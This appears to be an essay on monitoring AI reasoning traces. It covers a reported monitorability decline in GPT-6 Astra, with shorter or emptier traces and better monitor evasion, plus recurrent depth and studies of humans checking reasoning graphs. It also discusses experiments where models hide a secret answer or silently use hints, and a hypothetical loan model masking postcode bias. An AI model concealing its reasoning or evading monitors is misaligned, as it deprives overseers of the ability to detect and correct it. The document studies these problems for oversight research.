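The outlook for monitoring was better at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced the evaluations by Guan and colleagues, reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not appear to reduce monitorability much.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to further details from the card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's traces were often shorter, left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. Monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so shorter output doesn't fully explain the decline.

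AISI's independent tests, which The Stack also describes, found that Astra could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, and that the reasoning it did write was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, but did find it better than Sol at controlling its trace. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors better than GPT-6 Astra did.

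A model's traces can become less informative without its behavior getting worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. But if the flagging relied partly on traces, some of the difference could be due to Astra's traces containing less for a monitor to notice. Evidence from the models' actions would be more convincing.

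Recovering premise links doesn't help when the model didn't write the relevant steps. If Astra left its trace empty and answered that the kitchen warms, there would be no dependency graph to build. A short trace might produce a graph with no visible errors because the difficult part is missing, so a checker needs to ask whether the premises are sufficient as well as whether the links are correct.

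The model could still write an entailment tree after answering. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, such trees could become more useful for checking conclusions, and methods that recover structure from traces could become less useful.

### Recurrent depth and the causes of the decline

Two days before Astra's release, the technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had changed the model's architecture in a way that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Kahn (2026) writes in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* that part of the model uses recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer.

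An ordinary Transformer sends information through each layer once before producing the next token. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this limits how far a model can reason before it has to write something down. A model with recurrent depth passes information through some of its layers several times before producing the next token.

Suppose a model has L layers and repeats k of them so that information passes through them r times. The number of layer computations in sequence before the next token is then

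D = L − k + r × k

A model with 60 layers, 20 of which run four times, has an effective depth of 60 − 20 + 80 = 120 layers, twice that of the same model without loops. The extra depth could let the model combine the heat returned to the room with the motor's heat before writing a word, but it doesn't show that the model reasons this way.

*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, sets out a way to measure roughly the longest chain of dependent computations a model can perform without putting the results into readable text. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the concept of opaque serial depth. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and intends the measure to help with that.

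Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report about Astra was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that the company had used recurrent depth.

OpenAI was confident that changes to the architecture had not made Astra harder to monitor. It linked the decline in monitorability to the model's greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* (2026), a commentary on the system card, also argues that some people read too much into the news about recurrent depth.

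OpenAI's November 2026 study of the causes complicates this explanation, because Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes do improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. This doesn't necessarily contradict the September statement, since architectural changes can have this effect without accounting for most of Astra's decline. To find out whether they do account for most of it, researchers would need to compare versions of Astra that were trained alike and differ only in whether they have recurrent depth.

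The link that the study found between predicting text well and reasoning without a trace rests on a measure called perplexity. For N tokens, its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1 / N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A model has lower perplexity when it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. According to OpenAI figures in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the company's main evaluation set, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively. OpenAI expects further models to reach 0.68 to 0.70. This progress made written reasoning useful, but it may eventually let models do much of that reasoning without writing it down.

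This would be a harder problem than a single unusual architecture, because every developer wants its models to predict text better. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they reach a specific monitoring goal, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, OpenAI had earlier found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. In some applications, a developer could therefore get readable reasoning by choosing the smaller model and accepting the extra computation.

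### Summaries in place of traces

Outsiders can't check a trace that its developer keeps private, even if it is complete and readable. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. ReasoningFlow's traces came from models with publicly available parameters. Much of what outsiders know about the structure of traces may therefore not apply to the leading closed models.

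A readable summary can omit what a checker needs. For the refrigerator problem, the summary might be that the model considered the heat flows and concluded that the room warms. This leaves out the first, mistaken answer and the individual premises. A dependency graph extracted from this summary would show its structure, not that of the original reasoning.

The Stack reports that in AISI's tests of Astra, OpenAI's public interface failed to provide up to 80% of reasoning summaries on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI later had access to full traces from OpenAI models, but Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) notes a temporary restriction on which models could process them. An auditor needs permission to use suitable tools as well as to see the text.

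UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include evidence from a system's actions and outputs as well as its trace. Actions and outputs are especially important when the trace is missing or private.

A developer that doesn't want to publish traces, partly because competitors can train their own models on them, could publish a short entailment tree with each important answer. The tree would reveal less than the trace, and outsiders could check its premises and inferences, which they can't do with a vague summary. They couldn't tell whether the model had deliberately left something out.

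## Do people find more errors when reasoning is shown as a graph?

A published entailment tree helps outsiders only if they find mistakes in it that they would have missed in prose. Premise links helped automated checkers with short mathematical solutions, but people skim, get tired, and may trust an argument more because it is neatly laid out.

### The same arithmetic in four formats

The most direct test comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They used solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems, each four to seven steps long. Most contained a planted error of one of nine kinds, such as a miscalculation, a missing step, a wrong unit conversion or an invented fact. A program displayed the solutions in four formats:

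- **Plain text:** The steps appear as ordinary paragraphs.
- **Interactive text:** The steps appear one at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. A side panel repeats the problem and lists its main quantities, and each quantity keeps its own color throughout.
- **Pseudo-code:** The panel and colors are the same, but each step is a line of simple code.
- **Graph:** The panel, colors and buttons are the same, but the quantities are nodes in a diagram, and the links between them are the operations that produce one quantity from others.

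The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four whose response times suggested guessing or distraction. Each of the remaining 125 saw ten solutions in a single format. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
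| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues report that all three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. No two formats differed significantly in time. However, the paper's statistics need correcting. It gives the same overall test result (H = 13.12) for judging solutions, locating errors and time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three. One of the pairwise results for locating errors, U = 300.8, is impossible because U is always a whole or half number.

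The graph leads plain text by 12.1 points, but interactive text, which has the same panel, colors and buttons, leads plain text by 7.1. That leaves about 5 points for the graph itself, and about 6 of its 19-point lead in locating errors. The differences among the three interactive formats were not significant, so the graph itself may contribute nothing.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing links, because the graph also changes the wording and no group saw the same diagram without the links. The graph's nodes are also numbers, whereas an entailment tree's nodes are statements. A diagram of quantities can show nearly all of an arithmetic argument, but a diagram of the refrigerator argument would have to contain full sentences, so it would save the reader much less work.

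### One correct solution in ten

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were faulty, so a student who called every solution faulty would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The graph group's 85.6% could mean that its students caught 95% of the faulty solutions and rejected every correct one, or that they caught 84% and accepted every correct one.

The results for locating errors make the first possibility less worrying. Someone who named steps at random would be right at most a quarter of the time, so students who located 85% of the errors were clearly finding them. But these results don't measure false alarms. Each format had only about 31 students, and each student saw one correct solution, so an estimated false-alarm rate of 20% would have a margin of error of plus or minus about 14 percentage points.

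False alarms matter more when a model is usually right. Suppose nine in ten answers are correct, the reverse of the proportion in the study. If a format helps readers catch an additional 12% of the wrong answers, they catch 12 more errors per 1,000 answers. If it also raises the false-alarm rate by two percentage points, they wrongly flag 18 more of the 900 correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but say that a balanced test of all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they considered too tiring. They could have shown each student five correct and five faulty solutions and varied the kinds of error between students.

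The students could also have solved these problems themselves. That helps isolate the act of checking, but a person overseeing a stronger model often can't work out the answer alone.

### When structure makes people trust wrong answers

The colors in that study follow an idea from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), whose own experiment had a much less encouraging result. In *HoT*, a model marks the key facts in a question, then marks the phrases in its answer that use them in matching colors. The colors are a simple kind of premise link from the answer back to the question.

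Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading-comprehension questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong, and the models had made the mistakes themselves. Some students saw the text with the highlights, and others saw it without them.

The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students recognized 84.5% of the right answers with highlights and 78.8% without, but they caught only 54.8% of the wrong answers with highlights, versus 72.2% without. Scores varied widely and each group had about 30 students, so the gain of under six points on right answers could easily be chance. The 17-point drop on wrong answers is much less likely to be.

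Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights could still improve accuracy overall. If r is the share of answers that are right, the change in a checker's accuracy, in percentage points, is

Δ = 5.66r − 17.38(1 − r)

Highlights improve students' overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But accuracy is a poor measure for oversight, because accepting a wrong answer is often worse than questioning a right one. Students accepted 45 of every 100 wrong answers with highlights and 28 without, and that difference doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong.

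A matching color shows where a phrase came from, not whether the model used it correctly. In the sentence "The open refrigerator cools the kitchen", both nouns would match the question even though the claim is false. A reader in a hurry may assume from the match that somebody has already checked the sentence.

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain why error detection was better with colors in one and worse in the other. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit, planted the errors and made students name the faulty step. Having to name it may have forced the students to read every step, whatever the format.

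### Arguments for people who can't check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most of their participants couldn't solve. The problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and the participants were high-school graduates with enough background to follow an explanation. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each format had 25 participants.

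| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Their figures support this only in part, because the full trace left the acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Each format had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so gaps of four to seven points could be due to chance.

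One-sided arguments misled people most often here. An entailment tree written after the answer is also a one-sided argument, although none of these formats had premise links. People did better when they saw arguments on both sides, which gives some support to asking for a tree for each plausible answer.

The ratings suggest that asking people whether a format helped them may be a poor way to evaluate it. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they said it had not helped. Participants rated the one-sided arguments most favorably, calling them helpful in 83% of responses.

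*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. When an explanation contained inconsistencies, however, people relied less on wrong answers than they did with a consistent explanation or none. A display that highlights contradictions might therefore help more than one that hides them. In the refrigerator trace, the *attack* link between the two answers would highlight the contradiction.

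### Tools for long traces

A seven-step solution fits on one screen, but a reasoning trace may run to hundreds of steps. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a tool for traces of dozens to more than 100 steps. They first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who looked for errors in a faulty trace.

Of the nine users, some began by asking whether the plan was reasonable, some went straight to key assumptions or results, and some treated repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Several found the trace too long, and four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions, especially where the model corrected itself or changed direction. Users also checked claims against web searches and their own knowledge, and no display of the trace can replace those checks.

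ReasonDiag works as follows:

1. A language model labels the role of each sentence, such as planning or computing, and sets aside sentences that make no checkable claim.
2. It finds the premises of each remaining sentence, using one query per step as PARC does.
3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about each claim. It flags the claim if the evidence contradicts it, conflicts or is missing.
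4. The language model translates each step and its premises into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the step follows. Even a small unstated assumption makes the step fail.
5. The interface marks the errors in red, draws arcs to the later steps that depend on them, and shows the premise links in a graph beside the original text.

Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's error detection on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences that people had labelled. Averaged over the traces, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5, given a simple prompt asking whether each sentence was wrong, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct.

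Of the false alarms, 44% were steps that ReasonDiag flagged only because premise links connected them to an earlier flagged step. In one trace, ReasonDiag rejected a correct statement about sums of consecutive integers because the web search found a similar claim that meant something different. This led to a run of 18 flagged steps. Chen and colleagues reply that a user can follow the run back to its source and dismiss it all at once. That is plausible if the user recognizes that the original statement is correct.

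Sixteen people, from fields including finance and ocean engineering, then used ReasonDiag on two traces. One was a 97-step attempt at a mathematics problem. A mathematics student selected the final answer, followed the red links backwards and found a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

In the other trace, the model tried to answer a factual question about the New York Yankees' 1977 baseball season. A doctoral student noticed that it had recalled some statistics with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated them as established. He also found that the model had abandoned a line of reasoning about one player, Roy White, without making the necessary comparison. These are good examples of how premise links can help people check reasoning outside a calculation. The links connected the model's doubt to a confident conclusion much later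 in the text.

Participants rated ReasonDiag's helpfulness at an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. The paper claims an advantage over reading plain text, but the study had no plain-text group, and the paper doesn't report how many errors participants found or missed. Given the misleading ratings that Palod and colleagues collected, high helpfulness ratings are weak evidence that people made better judgments.

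According to the comments, participants could usually diagnose a factual error at once from the evidence on the screen, but subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. Participants often complained about dense links, and one found it "impossible to tell which node connects to which" when many lines crossed.

In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) showed four experts three displays of a model's reasoning: a graph, a set of nested boxes and a timeline. They dropped the graph because it offered no advantage in dense traces over reading from left to right or top to bottom. In the main study, 18 people understood the model's reasoning more accurately, and with less effort, using the boxes or the timeline than using the raw text. Those two displays group the trace into phases and summarize them, but don't show which premises support a conclusion.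 The study tested how well people understood the model's strategy, so we can't conclude from it whether they would catch more mistakes.

Crossing lines are a problem only when an interface draws the whole graph. It could instead keep the trace as text and, when the reader selects a step, show the two or three sentences that step depends on. ReasonDiag already highlights related steps when a user points at one. For a trace of 400 steps, this may be a better way to use premise links than drawing them all.

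### People checking arguments outside mathematics

The evidence outside mathematics is thinner. *Graphionale* (2026), which examines how graphs of a model's reasoning affect people's decisions, comes closest to entailment trees. To design the graphs, the researchers had ten people read explanations of answers to CommonsenseQA questions, first as text and then as a graph of premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion. The participants described their difficulties and sketched improvements. But most adults can answer such everyday questions unaided, so this design exercise doesn't show whether graphs help people oversee a model on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

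*ProoFVer* (2021) tested proofs for fact-checking. Its system breaks a claim into phrases, relates each phrase to the evidence and derives a verdict from those relations. People who saw the proof, with the relations put into plain English, predicted the system's verdict 81.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for people who saw only the evidence. However, people can predict a verdict without being able to judge whether it is right, since a clear proof with a false step makes the wrong verdict just as easy to predict.

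Other work shows that people can judge an argument's premises separately from its inference. Crowdworkers labelled proofs of wrong answers for Tafjord and colleagues. One proof concluded that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The workers could accept the inference and reject the second premise. Nobody gave the same arguments to another group as prose, so we can't tell how much the layout helped.

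Close checking also finds gaps that casual reading misses. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021), annotators examined explanations from three datasets that researchers had used as models of good explanation. On average, only 20.4% were valid arguments with nothing superfluous. In WorldTree, the source of most of EntailmentBank's premises, only 12.2% met that standard, although just 6.1% contained logical errors. Missing premises were a common problem, and an explicit tree should make them easier to see.

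None of these results shows that experts find more mistakes in a long legal, medical or political argument when they can see its premise links. Chen and colleagues say they have not tested their display on legal arguments, where an "error" may be a matter of opinion and a red mark may be too definite.

### The missing experiment

A convincing test would give experts long traces from a strong reasoning model on questions in their own field. For example, lawyers might judge whether a contract allows one side to withdraw. The mistakes should be the model's own, and a separate panel should decide in advance which answers are wrong and which errors caused them to be wrong. Otherwise, participants could get credit for finding the many faulty steps that never affect the answer.

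An experiment should vary only the premise links and give every participant the same summary, colors, search function and step controls. One group would have no links, one would have links checked by people, and one would have automatically extracted links. A fourth group could have plausible but wrong links. If that group accepted more wrong answers than the group without links, the appearance of structure would be creating false trust.

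To test whether graphs help people find errors, researchers should make half of the answers wrong and report separately how often participants accept right and wrong answers. They should also give every group the same amount of time and record which step each participant thinks is wrong.

Such a test would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ in the share of wrong answers caught, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

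n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

judgments of wrong answers. For a rise from 70% to 80%, n is about 290. If each expert judges six wrong and six right answers, that means about 50 experts per group, and somewhat more because one person's judgments tend to be alike. At half an hour per trace, four groups would need about 1,200 hours of expert time, twice what it took to build EntailmentBank.

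The results should also be broken down by type of mistake. Links probably help most when a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, since they put the relevant sentences side by side. They probably help less with a false premise, which readers can recognize only if they know the subject. They could hurt when the model has ignored a relevant fact, such as the frozen food in the refrigerator, because a reader who only follows links back from the answer may never see that fact.

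## Does the written structure show what produced the answer?

A reader who follows premise links back from an answer learns which sentences in the text support it, but the model may have used something else to produce the answer. In the refrigerator trace, line 6 (the heat returns to the room) follows from lines 4 and 5. An annotator would link it to those lines whether the model derived it from them, recalled it from training, or wrote it because line 3 had raised the subject of heat.

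Selection-Inference avoids some of the doubt about what produced the answer by limiting what the model sees at each step. In an ordinary trace, the model can use every earlier sentence at every step, so researchers have to interfere with the model and see what changes to find out which ones it used.

### Hiding one sentence from the rest

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 traces from a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The traces covered ten competition mathematics problems and averaged 144 sentences. One of the paper's methods measures how much a sentence affects each later one.

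A Transformer draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to sentence i, run the model over the same trace again, and compare the probabilities it gives to later tokens with and without the block. If sentence j has T tokens, the effect is

effect of i on j = (1 / T) × Σ log KL(pₜ, pₜ′)

Here pₜ is the model's usual probability distribution for token t, and pₜ′ is the distribution with sentence i blocked. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

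Suppose the model normally gives the word "returns" in line 6 a probability of 0.8, but only 0.3 when it can't use line 4. That drop would count towards line 4's effect on line 6. The other lines stay in place, so the method aims to capture direct effects. Line 4 also affects line 8, but mostly through line 6, which the model can still read when line 4 is blocked.

A second method measures a sentence's total effect. The model continues the trace 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. Bogdan and colleagues then compare the final answers, ignoring continuations in the second set that begin with a similar sentence.

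One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits and gets 20. In sentence 13, it sets out to convert the number to decimal first, which leads it to the correct answer. Its chance of ending up with the right answer falls over sentences 6 to 12 and then jumps at sentence 13.

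Sentence 13 had a large effect on the outcome, but an entailment tree would leave it out because it is a plan and supports no conclusion. Plans and changes of direction generally affected the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. Even a perfect set of premise links would therefore omit much of what influences a model's answer.

### Why causal scores and text links disagree

Lee and colleagues, who built ReasoningFlow, tested whether the blocking method could recover the links in their graphs. They used it to score pairs of steps in traces by QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on the AIME and GPQA questions. If the graphs describe the model's computation, high-scoring pairs should tend to be linked.

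For both models and both sets of questions, the scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that links each step to the one, two or three steps just before it, without using the model. Lee and colleagues also examined 30 of the highest-scoring pairs of steps that had no link in their graphs. The graph was wrong in seven cases, and in the other 23 the steps had only a distant connection in the text or none.

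They conclude that the causal dependencies between steps don't match the structure of the text. One reading is that the text is misleading, because it presents line 6 as a consequence of lines 4 and 5 while the model reaches line 6 some other way. If so, a checker should not treat a dependency graph as a record of how the model reasoned.

Alternatively, the blocking method may be a poor measure of what the model uses. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in a situation unlike any in its training, so its probabilities may change for reasons unrelated to the argument. They compared the method with resampling and found an average correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two methods measure somewhat different things, so they were unlikely to agree perfectly, but with a correlation of 0.20, the blocking results could still contain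 a lot of error.

The method can also miss a premise that the model already knows. If line 4 is hidden, a model that learned about refrigerators in training can still predict line 6, so the score will be low even though line 6 depends on that fact. This problem is probably worse outside mathematics, where premises are often common knowledge. A calculated number that appears only once in a trace is much harder for the model to fill in when hidden. Conversely, a nearby sentence can influence a line's wording without supporting its claim.

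Lee and colleagues cite another study in which researchers trained a program to recover the correct premise links from a model's internal activations on synthetic logic problems. The activations therefore contained information about the structure, but the model may not have used it.

A better test would change the content of a premise. If researchers edited line 4 so that the refrigerator releases its heat outdoors, the model should conclude that the kitchen cools. A model that still concluded that the kitchen warms would probably be ignoring the line, unless it had noticed the mistake and corrected it. Until researchers run such tests on a large scale, the disagreement is weak evidence that the text is misleading, but it also gives no reason to treat a premise link as a cause.

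### How much do the premises explain?

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) applies a less strict test, measuring how much of the model's dependence on earlier steps the premise links account for.

Their semantic graph defines a step's premises in nearly the same way as PARC, and a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, extracts them. The model under test then predicts the words of each step three times: with all the earlier steps, with only the premises, and with no earlier steps. Two quantities follow for each step:

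D₁ = Σ KL(all earlier steps, premises only)

D₂ = Σ KL(premises only, no earlier steps)

D₁ is the extra influence of steps that aren't premises, and D₂ is the influence of the premises. The unfaithfulness score is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). If D₁ is 0.5 and D₂ is 2.0 for line 6, the score is 20%, so the premises account for 80% of the measured influence. To score a whole response, Liu and colleagues add up D₁ and D₂ over all its steps.

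They also tested whether the score rises when a model hides something. In one condition, the prompt gave the model its own earlier answer, attributed it to an expert, and told the model not to reveal this. In another, it secretly gave the model an outline of the solution. The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs.

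| Task | Part scored | Ordinary prompt | Secret answer | Secret outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole response | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Final answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole response | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole response | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

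With an ordinary prompt, the premises account for about three quarters to four fifths of the measured influence over a whole response, and nearly all of it for the final answer. This is more encouraging than Lee and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible because premises are often the nearest steps, and nearby steps influence a model whether or not they are premises. A useful control would replace each step's premises with the same number of nearest steps and measure how much influence those account for.

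The secret answer raised the score of the final answer on all three tasks, but not the score of the whole response, which fell on 2WikiMultiHopQA. An auditor who looked only at whole responses would therefore have missed the deception. The secret outline clearly affected whole-response scores only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, though it raised them slightly on the mathematics problems.

Scores were higher on the one task outside mathematics, but this may result from how the score is defined. A step that takes a fact straight from a Wikipedia paragraph needs no earlier step, so its D₂ is zero, and any influence from earlier steps counts as unfaithful. Line 7 of the refrigerator trace, on the motor's heat, has the same problem. Line 3 ("the heat has to go somewhere") may well have prompted the model to mention the motor. The score would count that influence as unfaithful even though nothing is hidden,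 so it can't distinguish a concealed reason from an ordinary change of topic.

The score also doesn't account for anything outside the earlier steps. If the model answers the refrigerator question from memory, D₁ and D₂ for the answer are both close to zero, and the score could be almost anything. So the measure can fail in the case that most worries people about faithfulness.

The required format seems to matter. The responses in the table had to use numbered steps, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. When Liu and colleagues dropped this requirement on MATH, the average score with an ordinary prompt was 9.2% for the final answer and 27.8% for the whole response. Perhaps explicit steps bring the text closer to what the model uses. But a language model had to divide the free-form text into steps, and the two averages cover different selections of questions, so the comparison is only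 suggestive.

Training has done little to improve the score so far. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on its own correct MATH solutions, with and without an added incentive to rely on the premises. The whole-response score was 17.3% before fine-tuning, 19.7% after fine-tuning with the incentive, and 19.8% after fine-tuning without it. A lower score wouldn't guarantee better answers, since they found no consistent relation between faithfulness and correctness.

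The results come only from ordinary language models writing fairly short solutions, so they may not hold for the long traces of reasoning models.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

The best-known evidence against taking a model's reasoning at face value comes from experiments with hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

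*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models mention the hints they use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models, but the results show that a fluent, detailed trace can omit something that changed the answer.

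Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models often don't mention hints but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. A hint can change the reasoning a model writes, and that reasoning can then change the answer, even if the model never mentions the hint.

Suppose the refrigerator question comes with the hint "An expert thinks the kitchen cools". The model writes that cold air comes out of the open door, so the kitchen cools, and doesn't mention the expert. The text is incomplete, but the model may still have reached its answer through the bad argument about cold air.

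To test for this, Zaman and Srivastava mixed and matched questions and chains of thought. They measured the probability p of the hinted answer and calculated two effects:

direct effect = p(hint, original chain) − p(no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted chain) − p(no hint, original chain)

The model wrote the hinted chain after seeing the hint, but the chain doesn't mention it. Suppose the model gives "cools" a probability of 0.10 with no hint and its original chain. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the original chain raises this to 0.30. Leaving the hint out but using the hinted chain raises it to 0.60. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.50, so the hint affects the answer more through the written steps than directly.

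With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models tested, on all three question sets, which included ARC and OpenBookQA. The results were less consistent for Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning model tested. When the hint was in the question's metadata, the written steps made the hinted answer less likely.

Undetected mentions of the hint could affect this result. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to detect mentions, and it found only 31% of them, so some of the "silent" chains may have named the hint. Moving such a chain to the question without a hint would introduce the hint there. Two of their other tests gave the same findings when they used only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

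They also had the models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% in 16 attempts for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They interpret the increase as a sign that models leave the hint out for brevity. But the chance of at least one mention can only rise as k grows. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance over 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but a checker who reads one trace would still miss the hint most of the time.

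The evidence from swapping chains is more useful to someone checking an argument. If the hint affects the answer through the written steps, the faulty step is on the page, and a checker can reject "cold air comes out, so the kitchen cools" without knowing about the expert. If the hint affects the answer directly, the written reasoning may support a different answer from the one the model gives, and a checker can catch that too. Step checking fails when the model writes a convincing argument for a false conclusion, whether or not a hint prompted it.

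### Is unfaithful reasoning useless for oversight?

The hint experiments give good evidence, at least for the models tested, that written reasoning often omits what determined the answer. Some people conclude that written reasoning is useless for oversight, but this assumes that nobody can oversee a model without knowing what determined its answers. That assumption is too broad, because people oversee models for different purposes.

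Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her landlord must return her deposit. The model infers that she hopes the answer is yes, and it chooses that answer for that reason alone. It then writes a short entailment tree. The first premise is that the lease requires the landlord to return the deposit within 30 days unless he sends a list of damage. The second is that she moved out 45 days ago and he has sent no list. The conclusion is that he must return the deposit.

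A housing adviser can check the lease, the date and the tenant's mail, and see that the conclusion follows. The argument is good even though it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so its unfaithfulness doesn't make it less useful to her. She should also read the rest of the lease for exceptions, but she would have to do that even if the argument were perfectly faithful.

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and the model refuses one applicant because of his postcode. It approves people with the same debts and income who live elsewhere. Its written explanation is that his debts are too high for his income. This is true, and the bank's rules allow a refusal on those grounds, so every step of the explanation passes a check.

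The bank wants to know how the model will treat the next thousand applicants, and the written reasons would lead it to predict wrongly. Checking more steps or drawing a better graph won't help, because the postcode isn't in the text. The argument from unfaithfulness largely holds here. The bank would learn more by submitting the same application with different postcodes.

Even then, the trace isn't worthless. If it mentions the postcode, the bank has found a serious problem. Silence counts for much less. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that the postcode influenced a decision, and the model mentions such influences 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints. If the model never mentions a postcode that it didn't use, a silent trace lowers the probability only to

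(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%

Reading more traces would help if the model sometimes mentions postcodes, but it may never do so. When Zaman and Srivastava put the hint in the metadata, the small models rarely mentioned it, and extra attempts made little difference.
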